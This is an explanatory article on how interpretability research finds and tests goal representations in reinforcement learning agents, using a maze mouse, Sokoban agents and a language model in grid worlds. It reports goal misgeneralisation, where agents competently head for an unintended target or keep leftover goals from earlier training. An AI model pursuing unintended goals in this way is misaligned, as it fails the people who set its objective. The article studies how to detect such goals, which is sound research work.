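# How far internal goal representations explain the actions of reinforcement learning agents

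## A maze agent with two possible goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a reward when it does what its designers want, and over many attempts it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. Most modern agents run on neural networks, and nobody writes a goal into these networks by hand. But researchers have found numbers inside trained agents that seem to represent what the agent is heading for. It is much less clear how much of the agent's behaviour these numbers explain, and a simulated mouse in a maze shows why.

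Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. For one of these networks, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner of the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then ran that network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner, and sometimes went to neither. The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the corner region and off the route to the corner, so that the mouse had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of those mazes.

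Going to the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which the reward expresses, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to pursue. They contrast goal misgeneralisation with a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders. The mouse still finds its way through an unfamiliar maze, but it goes to the wrong place.

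Training only weakly distinguished the two goals, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" usually called for the same moves. But the cheese could lie on any free square of the corner region and only the cheese earned reward, so a mouse that went to the corner and stopped there would often have gone unrewarded. Mini and colleagues report that two sister networks, trained with the cheese in the top-right square or the top-right 2×2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. Larger regions made cheese-seeking more likely, but Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. Less variation in position was enough in CoinRun, a platform game whose coin normally lies at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coin over the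 rightmost 20% of each level during training, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere.

### The network and its training

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities over its possible actions. Here the policy is a neural network with 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and returns probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. The agent draws its move from those probabilities, so it may act differently when given the same image again. The network has no memory of earlier steps.

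Most of the network's computation happens in 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, whose positions correspond to places in the image. Each number is an activation, a value the network computes while processing one observation. The layers form three blocks, each with one convolution, a pooling step that shrinks the grid, and two pairs of convolutions. The network adds each pair's output to that pair's input. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Eleven of these channels track the position of the cheese. They are the main candidates for goal features in this network, meaning activations, channels or directions in activation space that are supposed to represent what the agent is heading for.

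After the last block, the network splits into two outputs. One gives the action probabilities. The other, the critic, estimates how much more reward the agent will receive. The agent was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method that compares the result of each action with the critic's estimate. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, while keeping each change to the policy small. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes.

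These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse has to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner at the decision square, where the paths to them split. Until then, both goals require the same moves, so watching the mouse doesn't reveal which one it is pursuing. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square.

### Behaviour, representation and cause

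"The mouse is after the cheese" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the agent behaves as if it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues make this precise with a method from earlier work on "agents and devices". They compare how probable a path would be if it came from something pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be if it came from a device, a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first assumption but the reward is low, they say the policy has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that kept walking to the target's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation uses only the path, so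 the result does not depend on what happens inside the network. It also requires a list of possible goals and becomes intractable in large environments.

A stronger reading is that the network represents the goal, meaning that an observer can work out the position of the cheese from some of the network's activations. Researchers often check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given quantity from the activations. The strongest reading adds that the network uses this representation to choose its moves, so a different representation would have led to a different move.

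Behaviour alone cannot establish the stronger readings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may miss a target because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and that a system with other goals may behave well when doing so serves them.

Finding a representation does not establish that it drives the agent's actions. In CoinRun, the critic of Langosco and colleagues' agent assigned the highest values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The agent's actions did not follow this preference, even though the critic and policy share the same convolutional layers. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

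### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

A goal feature can predict actions without controlling them. Suppose a channel in the maze network is active wherever there is something yellow, such as the cheese. Since the mouse usually goes to the cheese, the channel predicts its route fairly well. But the later layers might get the cheese's position from other channels and not use this one, in which case editing it would not change the route.

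Conversely, a feature can cause the agent's behaviour without helping to predict how it differs between mazes. A feature that pulled the mouse towards the top right with the same strength in every maze could be responsible for every trip to the corner, and removing it would change the agent's behaviour drastically. But because its strength never varies, it wouldn't help predict whether the mouse will go to the corner or the cheese in a given maze.

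Experiments on language models show that some features a probe relies on affect the model's answers more than others, though we can only guess how far the numbers carry over to a small convolutional network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B and split it into many small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements that played no part in choosing the features, where the figures were about 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Features that mattered only to the probe therefore had a weak effect on the model's answers, but still some effect.

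Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in three language models, the direction in activation space that best detects a concept is different from the one that best changes the model's output. The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96–98% of the time, where chance is 50%. The difference between the average activations of the two groups did so only 60–89% of the time. For truthfulness, however, this second direction steered the model more effectively. The best detector moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so the size of the mismatch depends on the concept.

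An edit can also produce the expected action through a pathway that the network never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) documents that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, where they can switch on pathways that otherwise stay inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so that they knew exactly which edits depended on them. In one task, a search method that learns which direction to edit got 81–100% of its successes mainly through the planted pathways, at least for the kinds of pathway that show up in individual units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed clear signs of an unnatural pathway, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in one task when Liu and Chen barred the search from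 the most obvious directions. If an agent turns towards a new target after an edit, this shows that the edited activations can control it, but not that they normally do.

### Tests and a common scale

Several tests address these questions. Action agreement measures how often, across many states, the policy takes the action that an explanation predicts. Held-out prediction does the same for situations that weren't used to build the explanation, such as new mazes. Resampling replaces some activations with those the network produces on a different input, and shows whether the agent's choices follow the swapped-in information. Ablation removes the information, for example by setting the activations to zero. Steering edits the activations while the network runs, so that the agent acts as if its target were somewhere else.

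Raw results from such tests are hard to interpret. An explanation that predicts 85% of moves sounds good until one learns that a trivial guess gets 70%. A completeness score corrects for this:

completeness = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score reached without the explanation, and the ceiling is the best score any explanation could reach. Suppose a researcher predicts the mouse's move at 100 decision squares. Always answering "towards the cheese" gets 70 right, and using the explanation gets 85. The ceiling is below 100 because the agent draws its moves at random, and someone who knew the policy's exact probabilities would get 95. The score is then (85 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.6, so the explanation covers 60% of the distance from floor to ceiling.

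The score depends heavily on the choice of floor. If the floor is a blind guess among the five actions, which would get 20 right, the same predictions score (85 − 20) / (95 − 20), or about 0.87. A completeness score therefore means little unless the floor, the ceiling and the test are reported with it.

Researchers already use this ratio for circuits, which are sets of network components and connections thought to carry out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for finding circuits in language models, gives a circuit 0 if it performs no better than the network with every component ablated and 1 if it matches the intact network. The ratio can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48 because it favoured one continuation over another more than three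 times as strongly as the whole model did. That circuit presumably lacks the parts that weaken this preference, so its high score does not make it a complete explanation of the model. One of the two measures that *MIB* builds on the ratio counts distance from 1 in either direction, which is sensible when the aim is to explain a network rather than to get the strongest performance from part of it.

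### How a second goal escapes notice

The hypothesis that the maze agent only seeks cheese correctly predicts its choice in 71.4% of the mazes where it has to choose, even though it leaves out the corner. Scoring every step of every route would not expose this mistake, because all the steps before the decision square fit both goals. Those steps add correct predictions without distinguishing between the goals, so an average over all actions hides the errors that show the hypothesis is incomplete.

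Arghal and colleagues found something similar in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through a grid towards a goal square. The grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. On average, 97.2% of the model's moves were still optimal for reaching the goal square. But the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Describing the model as heading for the goal square fits almost all of its moves but doesn't account for its tendency to pick up the key.

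Leftover goals of this kind may be common in agents that go through several rounds of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained many of them further on a second object. After the second round, these agents were still drawn to the first object's colour and shape, even when the new object shared neither. The second round could not have revealed this preference because each maze held only the new target. Brown and Young found it by putting two objects in the same maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

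## How goal features are found in a network

To find goal features, researchers must choose which activations to examine and what to compare them with. They can't check 32,768 activations against every fact about a maze, so they start with a guess, such as that some part of the network represents the cheese's location. They then look for activations that fit this guess, which considerably affects what they find.

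### Picking channels by eye

Mini and colleagues used the simplest method, looking at pictures of the activations. They ran the network on the same maze with the cheese in different squares and drew a channel's activations as a coloured grid each time. In channel 55, a patch of positive activation appears at the place in the grid that matches the cheese's position, and it moves when the cheese moves. They judged that 11 of the 128 channels behave like this: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

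This method produces a list of channels but no score. Mini and colleagues stated no threshold for "tracks the cheese", so another team might have picked nine channels or fifteen. For some later experiments they used only seven of the eleven channels, which they called the effective ones.

Identifying goal channels by eye can produce false positives and miss real ones. A channel that responds to anything yellow would produce the same pictures as a cheese channel if the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze. A network can also spread the position of the cheese over many channels, none of which looks like cheese on its own. Visual inspection probably missed some cheese-tracking channels here, because moving the real cheese redirects the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels does.

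Mini and colleagues also warn that their selection may favour channels with an unusually strong effect on the agent's actions. If so, changing these channels would disturb the mouse more than changing 11 random ones, even if the selected channels had nothing to do with cheese. The team's comparison with random channels therefore can't fully remove this concern.

Pictures of activations can't show whether a channel affects where the mouse goes. Even a channel that tracks the cheese's position perfectly might be only part of the network's map, like a channel for walls.

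The method also works better for goals that can be moved. An experimenter can move the cheese around a maze and see which channels track its position, but the top-right corner is fixed. Mini and colleagues identified channels for the cheese but none for the corner, although the mouse often goes there.

### Channels that mean "up" or "right"

Another way to search the same network starts from the mouse's moves. It compares activations in two mazes that differ by one wall, placed so that the path to the cheese begins with "up" in one maze and "right" in the other. Since activations that are equal in both mazes cannot encode this difference, the ones that change a lot are candidates.

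In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 have a high sum when the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese is in the top-right 5×5 region, as in training, a sum above 30 means the path almost certainly leads up. Channel 73 responds in the same way to paths that lead right.

The label "the path to the cheese leads right" fits channel 73 in mazes like those used in training, but it is wrong when the cheese is elsewhere. In such mazes, when the mouse is on the decision square and the channel's activations add up to more than 30, the mouse's most likely path leads right in 98% of cases, but the cheese is to the right in only 33%. In nearly all the cases where the cheese is not to the right, the mouse still goes right, towards the corner. "Go right" is a better label, and it also fits training-style mazes.

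These channels do influence the mouse. When the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, going up is usually the wrong move, and setting the "up" channel, 121, to zero in such mazes raised the share in which the mouse reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. But "go up" may not be a goal feature at all. Only the final, fully connected layers lie between these channels and the action probabilities, so we should expect the channels to predict the next move. A "right" signal in channel 73 shows where the mouse will step, but not whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

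Some channels in this layer have a less simple meaning. A high value in channel 21, for example, seems to mean "down or left".

### Probes and the Sokoban agent

With a probe, researchers use a fitted formula instead of inspecting the network by eye. Some of the most detailed work with probes concerns Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

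Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent that plays this game plans ahead, even though it has no simulator in which to try out moves. The agent uses a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next. The network has three layers of 32 channels, each channel an 8×8 grid that matches the board, and it runs through the layers three times before every move.

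In Sokoban, the agent's goal includes which box should go to which target, and by what route. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores this information as two quantities for each square. The first, the agent's approach direction, is the direction the agent will move (up, down, left or right) when it next steps onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again. The second, the box push direction, is the direction the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could determine the correct values only after an episode had ended.

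Their simplest probe takes the 32 activations of one layer at one square and computes a score for each of the five answers:

score for answer *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is the list of 32 weights for answer *k*. To score each answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It then gives the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues fitted the 160 weights on 3,000 episodes and tested the probe on 1,000 episodes in other levels.

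Accuracy would overstate how well such a probe performs. The published error rates imply that the agent will never again step onto about 80% of the squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about 80% of the time. Bush and colleagues report F1 scores instead. For the prediction "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high, and a perfect probe scores 1.

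The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four approach directions at the third layer. It scored highest on box pushes at the second layer, between 0.91 and 0.93.

These answers might be readable directly from the board, in which case the probe's success would reveal nothing about the network. To check this, Bush and colleagues fitted a control probe to the raw observation of the square instead of the activations. For the agent's approach direction, the control probe scored 0 on three of the four directions and 0.23 on the fourth.

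This control is easy to beat, though, because the observation of a single square records only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target, the agent or nothing, and no weighted sum of that can produce a route. When both probes received a 3×3 patch of squares, the control's score rose to between 0.33 and 0.35, while the probe on the third layer's activations scored 0.87. A stronger control, such as a neural network trained on the whole board, would presumably do much better, since a competent player's moves are partly predictable from the position. The comparison still shows that the agent's network has already computed something about the future and stored it at the matching square, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

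Another experiment supports this. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probe's predictions of the agent's later behaviour became more accurate over those rounds. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's processing.

Probes can also provide evidence against a hypothesis about how an agent represents its plan. Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent stored its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a layer's entire grid of activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the raw observation, so the researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan in that form. Strictly, the result shows only that a weighted sum of the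 activations can't recover such a list, and the test would miss a list encoded in a more complicated way.

A high probe score also does not single out one concept. Probes for the direction the agent will leave a square did only moderately worse than probes for the direction it will enter, because the two are closely related. Choosing between such labels therefore depends on fairly small differences in score.

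A probe may rely on activations that correlate with the plan but don't store it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight both to channels that store the route and to channels that only correlate with it. Edits based on those probes redirected the agent less reliably than edits to the route channels.

### Labelling the Sokoban channels one by one

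Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of their network's channels (32 in each of three layers) directly, without using probes. The network has the same DRC design as the one Bush and colleagues studied, but it was trained separately and receives pixel images.

The team found 20 channels that track the future movement of boxes and 10 that track the future movement of the agent. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box off that square to the right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. Together, these 59 "path channels" hold the agent's route. Eight more mark objects, mostly targets. Four channels hold the agent's next action at the square where it stands, and another four spread that action over the whole grid, where the final layers can use it. They could not find a clear meaning for the remaining 21 channels.

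Many of these channels are offset from the board by a square or two, and in some the meaningful activations are negative. The researchers corrected for both, which makes the channels readable but also gives each one more chances to match some label by accident.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each path channel predicts moves at different distances into the future. For example, the AUC for the "box right" channel at eight moves is the probability that the channel is more active at a square from which the agent will push a box right in eight moves than at a square from which it won't. A channel unrelated to the move would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

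Short-term path channels predict moves with a high AUC up to about ten moves ahead. Long-term channels predict well for moves more than ten steps ahead, up to the end of the episode. The next-action channels have an AUC close to 1, but only for the next move. Both kinds of path channel appear to be necessary because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. When that happens, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the matching short-term channel becomes active.

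These channels predict moves far ahead, even though probes for "the action in *n* steps" did poorly, because a path channel indicates *where* the agent will push a box in a given direction and only roughly when. With four boxes on the board, that isn't enough to tell which stretch of the route comes next.

A high AUC also allows many false alarms if the predicted event is rare. Suppose pushes to the right will occur on 20 of 1,000 squares. A channel with an AUC of about 0.96 could flag 18 of those squares and 98 of the other 980, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

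Another check works in the opposite direction, measuring how much of a channel's activity its label accounts for. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from what is on each square now and which moves the agent will make later. The table gives the average correlation between the reconstructed and real activations, first using only the present board and then adding the future moves.

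| Group of channels | Number | Present board only | With future moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Agent movement and next action | 18 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Combined directions | 29 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Objects, mostly targets | 8 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No label | 21 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Future moves clearly matter for the path channels, but even the best-labelled ones have an average correlation of no more than 0.66, which corresponds to less than half of the variation in a channel (0.66² ≈ 0.44). Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because a list of yes-or-no facts leaves out routes that the network evaluates and then drops. The labelled and unlabelled groups also overlap, since one unlabelled channel reaches 0.68 and one channel in the combined group reaches only 0.22.

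The network's weights provide a different kind of evidence. The filters that connect path channels to one another extend a line of activation square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and obstacles contribute negative values that stop the line. This is what one would expect if the channels hold routes, and the evidence doesn't depend on how well the channels correlate with later moves.

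The team also automated part of the labelling, mainly by requiring an AUC above 0.95 for a label. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (an F1 score of 0.74). The method found 28 to 38 movement channels each in that network and four others with the same design, so this way of storing routes is probably not specific to one training run.

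### When several goals share the same channels

Inspecting channels works best when each one has a single meaning, which isn't guaranteed. When channels have more than one meaning, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a set of new features, only a few of which can be active at once. These features often have clearer meanings than the original channels, but they are unlabeled, so a researcher still has to work out what each one represents.

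*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a small agent that must learn from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. Some of the features match concepts in the task, and others match particular actions under a particular rule. There were only two possible rules, and the experimenters knew both, so the features were much easier to recognise than they would be in an agent with unknown goals.

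In Heist, a maze game, an agent collects up to three coloured keys to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that the same channels in the later convolutional layers of such an agent are active for every target, but at different levels, and that sparse autoencoders trained on those layers show the same pattern. Searching these layers for a "green-key channel" would therefore be misguided.

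A low probe score doesn't prove that a layer lacks the relevant information. In the first layer of the Heist agent, a probe on all the channels identified the current target only 20% of the time, although five individual channels there each detected the blue key with more than 90% accuracy.

### Labelled channels and explained behaviour

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 Sokoban channels, or 78%. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the agent's behaviour they have explained, because some channels affect its actions more than others. The four channels that spread the next action over the grid feed directly into the agent's choice, whereas the team describes the unlabelled ones as not very useful. Similarly, the 11 cheese channels in the maze network make up less than 9% of their layer, but that figure doesn't indicate how many of the mouse's choices depend on them.

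Labelling every relevant channel may also leave some behaviour unexplained. The path channels show which route the Sokoban agent has chosen, but not always why. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet say how the network determines when to switch. They also found that moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle could make it choose a different route, even when the change didn't affect which route was best.

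## Comparing predicted actions with the agent's actions

To test whether the mouse is heading for the cheese, a researcher must first turn this claim into predicted moves. This is easy in the maze because only one shortest path leads from the mouse to the cheese, and the predicted move is the first step on that path. The same procedure gives predictions for the rival hypothesis, that the mouse is heading for the top-right corner.

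The researcher can use the real position of the cheese as the target, which tests a goal, or the square where a cheese channel is most active, which tests a goal feature inside the network. The two targets can differ. Suppose the channel marks a square to the left of the real cheese and the mouse walks left. Only the prediction based on the channel would be right, which would be fairly good evidence that the channel matters.

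In a grid with open space, several first steps can be equally good. Researchers usually count every move on a shortest path as correct, which makes the test easier to pass. In an empty grid, two of the four directions bring the agent closer to a target that isn't in its own row or column, so random moves are correct almost half the time.

Top-action agreement is the share of states in which the predicted move is the policy's most probable move. Researchers can also compare the prediction with the move the agent made, which depends partly on chance. If the policy goes right with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4, the prediction "right" always matches the top action but matches the agent's move only about 60% of the time. Top-action agreement removes this randomness, but it doesn't show how close the moves' probabilities were.

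### Comparing whole distributions

Two other measures use all the action probabilities. Call the policy's probabilities *p* and those predicted by the explanation *q*. The total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the result:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σₐ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same range but compares both distributions with their average, *m* = ½(*p* + *q*):

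JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σₐ *p*(*a*) log₂(*p*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)) + ½ Σₐ *q*(*a*) log₂(*q*(*a*)/*m*(*a*))

Comparing *p* directly with *q* in this way gives an infinite result whenever the explanation assigns zero probability to a move the agent sometimes makes. Comparing each with the average of the two avoids this.

Suppose the mouse is at a square where right leads to the cheese, up leads to the corner and left leads back. Here are two explanations of its policy:

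| | Right | Up | Left | Top action matches | TV | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse's policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | | |
| "Always the cheese" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "The cheese or the corner" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | yes | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Top-action agreement can't separate the two explanations, while both distances clearly favour the second.

Mini and colleagues, who used total variation to measure how much their edits changed the maze policy, caution that averaging these distances over many squares doesn't show whether many squares changed slightly or a few pivotal ones changed a lot. An edit that reverses the mouse's choice at one square out of 100 can send it to the corner instead of the cheese, yet the average distance would be only 0.01.

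Divergence can also penalise harmless habits. Arghal and colleagues measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a language model's policy in a grid world and an optimal policy that splits its probability evenly between equally good moves. An agent that always goes right when right and up are equally good never makes a mistake, yet its divergence at such a square is 0.31.

### Forced moves

Suppose a researcher tests the prediction that the mouse heads for the cheese against its moves in 100 states. In 90 of them, the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, so only one move is sensible. In the other 10, the mouse has to choose between them, and it goes to the cheese five times and to the corner five times. The prediction matches all 90 moves in the first group and five of the 10 in the second, so it is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate where the goals differ.

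"Heads for the corner" also scores 95%. The two hypotheses contradict each other at all 10 states where the agent has a real choice, and tossing a coin at those states would be expected to score 95% too. If that score is the baseline, both explanations have a completeness of zero.

A high overall score still rules out an agent that wanders at random or gets stuck, so it is evidence that the mouse can navigate and is going to one of the two places. The researcher has to score the decision squares separately to find out which one.

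### How well a goal predicts actions

Raw agreement also doesn't account for how often predictions would be right by chance or how confident they were. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that accounts for both, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better the agent's decisions fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given utility function than they fit uniform guessing. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

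A utility function alone does not predict an agent's mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a set of model policies, from perfect pursuit of the goal through random behaviour to perfect avoidance. The measure uses whichever of these policies predicts the real agent best:

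MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(*D* | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is a model policy from the set, *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information the decision depends on, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. E_π averages the result over the decisions the agent makes. The first logarithm is higher when the model policy gives those decisions higher probability, and the second is the value for a uniform guess.

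In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees the cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. For a single decision, the model policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β sets how reliably the policy pursues the goal. The best fit is β = ln 2. The two actions, with utilities of 1 and −1, then get weights of 2 and ½, so the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a uniform guess, the average is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference between the two, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

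An agreement of 80% therefore gives a score of 0.19, which is 28% of the maximum, and an agreement of 50% gives a score of zero. A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, despite a raw agreement of 20%, because its moves are just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative, but use the unsigned version for simplicity.

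The measure also accounts for how hard a goal is to achieve by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, widening the goal region from one square to four. As the region grew, the optimal policy's score for the environment's own reward fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when an algorithm could search for the utility function that best fitted the agent, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the real one. Raw agreement between predicted and actual actions would be perfect throughout, since the policy was optimal for each reward.

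Forced moves still count in a goal's favour, though, because the comparison is with a guess among *all* actions. As a simplification, suppose that in the 100 states above, each hypothesis gives one fixed probability to the move it predicts and splits the rest equally among the other four actions. "Heads for the cheese" and "heads for the corner" then each score 1.34 per decision out of a possible 1.61, but only 0.22 per decision on the 10 real choices alone.

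The result also depends on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because the agent's goal can be described as doing exactly what it does. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think approaches that look inside a system also have trouble distinguishing goal-directed systems from others. This is a serious objection to ranking agents by how goal-directed they are, but it matters less when comparing two stated goals on the same set of choices, because the researcher only has to fix the goals and choices beforehand.

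MacDermott and colleagues suspect that looking inside the network could help to identify the right variables, and they suggest applying their measure to utility functions that take a network's hidden activations as input. They also point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different parts of the environment.

### Scoring a language model against its own map

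An agent that makes a wrong move may have a different goal, or it may have misjudged where things are. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) separate a model's goals from its skill using only its behaviour. They use subtasks to estimate the model's capabilities, then measure how fully it uses them for the goal it was given. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed by this standard. Arghal and colleagues instead tried to read the agent's picture of the world from its activations and judge its moves against that picture.

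Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole grid as text, writes its reasoning and then chooses up, down, left or right. Its instructions are to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15, with wall densities from 0 (no obstacles) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the team generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They found the optimal moves with A*, a standard search algorithm.

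The model made fewer optimal moves on larger and denser grids, as expected of an agent that is trying to reach the goal with limited skill. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not following a simple habit such as "mostly go right".

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to recover the model's map from its activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning. The probe also receives the coordinates of a square and predicts whether that square is a wall, open space, the agent, the goal or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every square produces a complete map. A probe with a hidden layer labelled about 69% to 75% of squares correctly, depending on grid size, while a linear probe never got above 40%. The activations therefore contain information about the map,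 but a weighted sum of them can't extract it well.

The decoded maps are imprecise. On 15×15 grids, the probe labelled the true goal square "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled "goal" were correct, which implies about a dozen supposed goals per map. The team therefore used only the most probable square for the agent and for the goal. According to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, these squares were correct about 80% of the time on 7×7 grids. On 15×15 grids, they were correct 40% of the time for the agent and 20% for the goal, though the average error was less than two squares.

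The researchers then ran the same search algorithm on the decoded maps and checked whether the model's moves were optimal there. On average, 82.5% of them were. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's apparent failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The results vary a lot with wall density:

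| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Errors on the true grid that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no errors |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The decoded map accounts best for errors in fairly open grids, where the model makes few of them. In mazes without loops, it accounts for little more than a third of the errors, and these mazes produced more than 40% of all errors if every density contributed the same number of moves. The 57.9% figure is an average over the five grid sizes. Averaging the five densities in the last column gives 61.1%.

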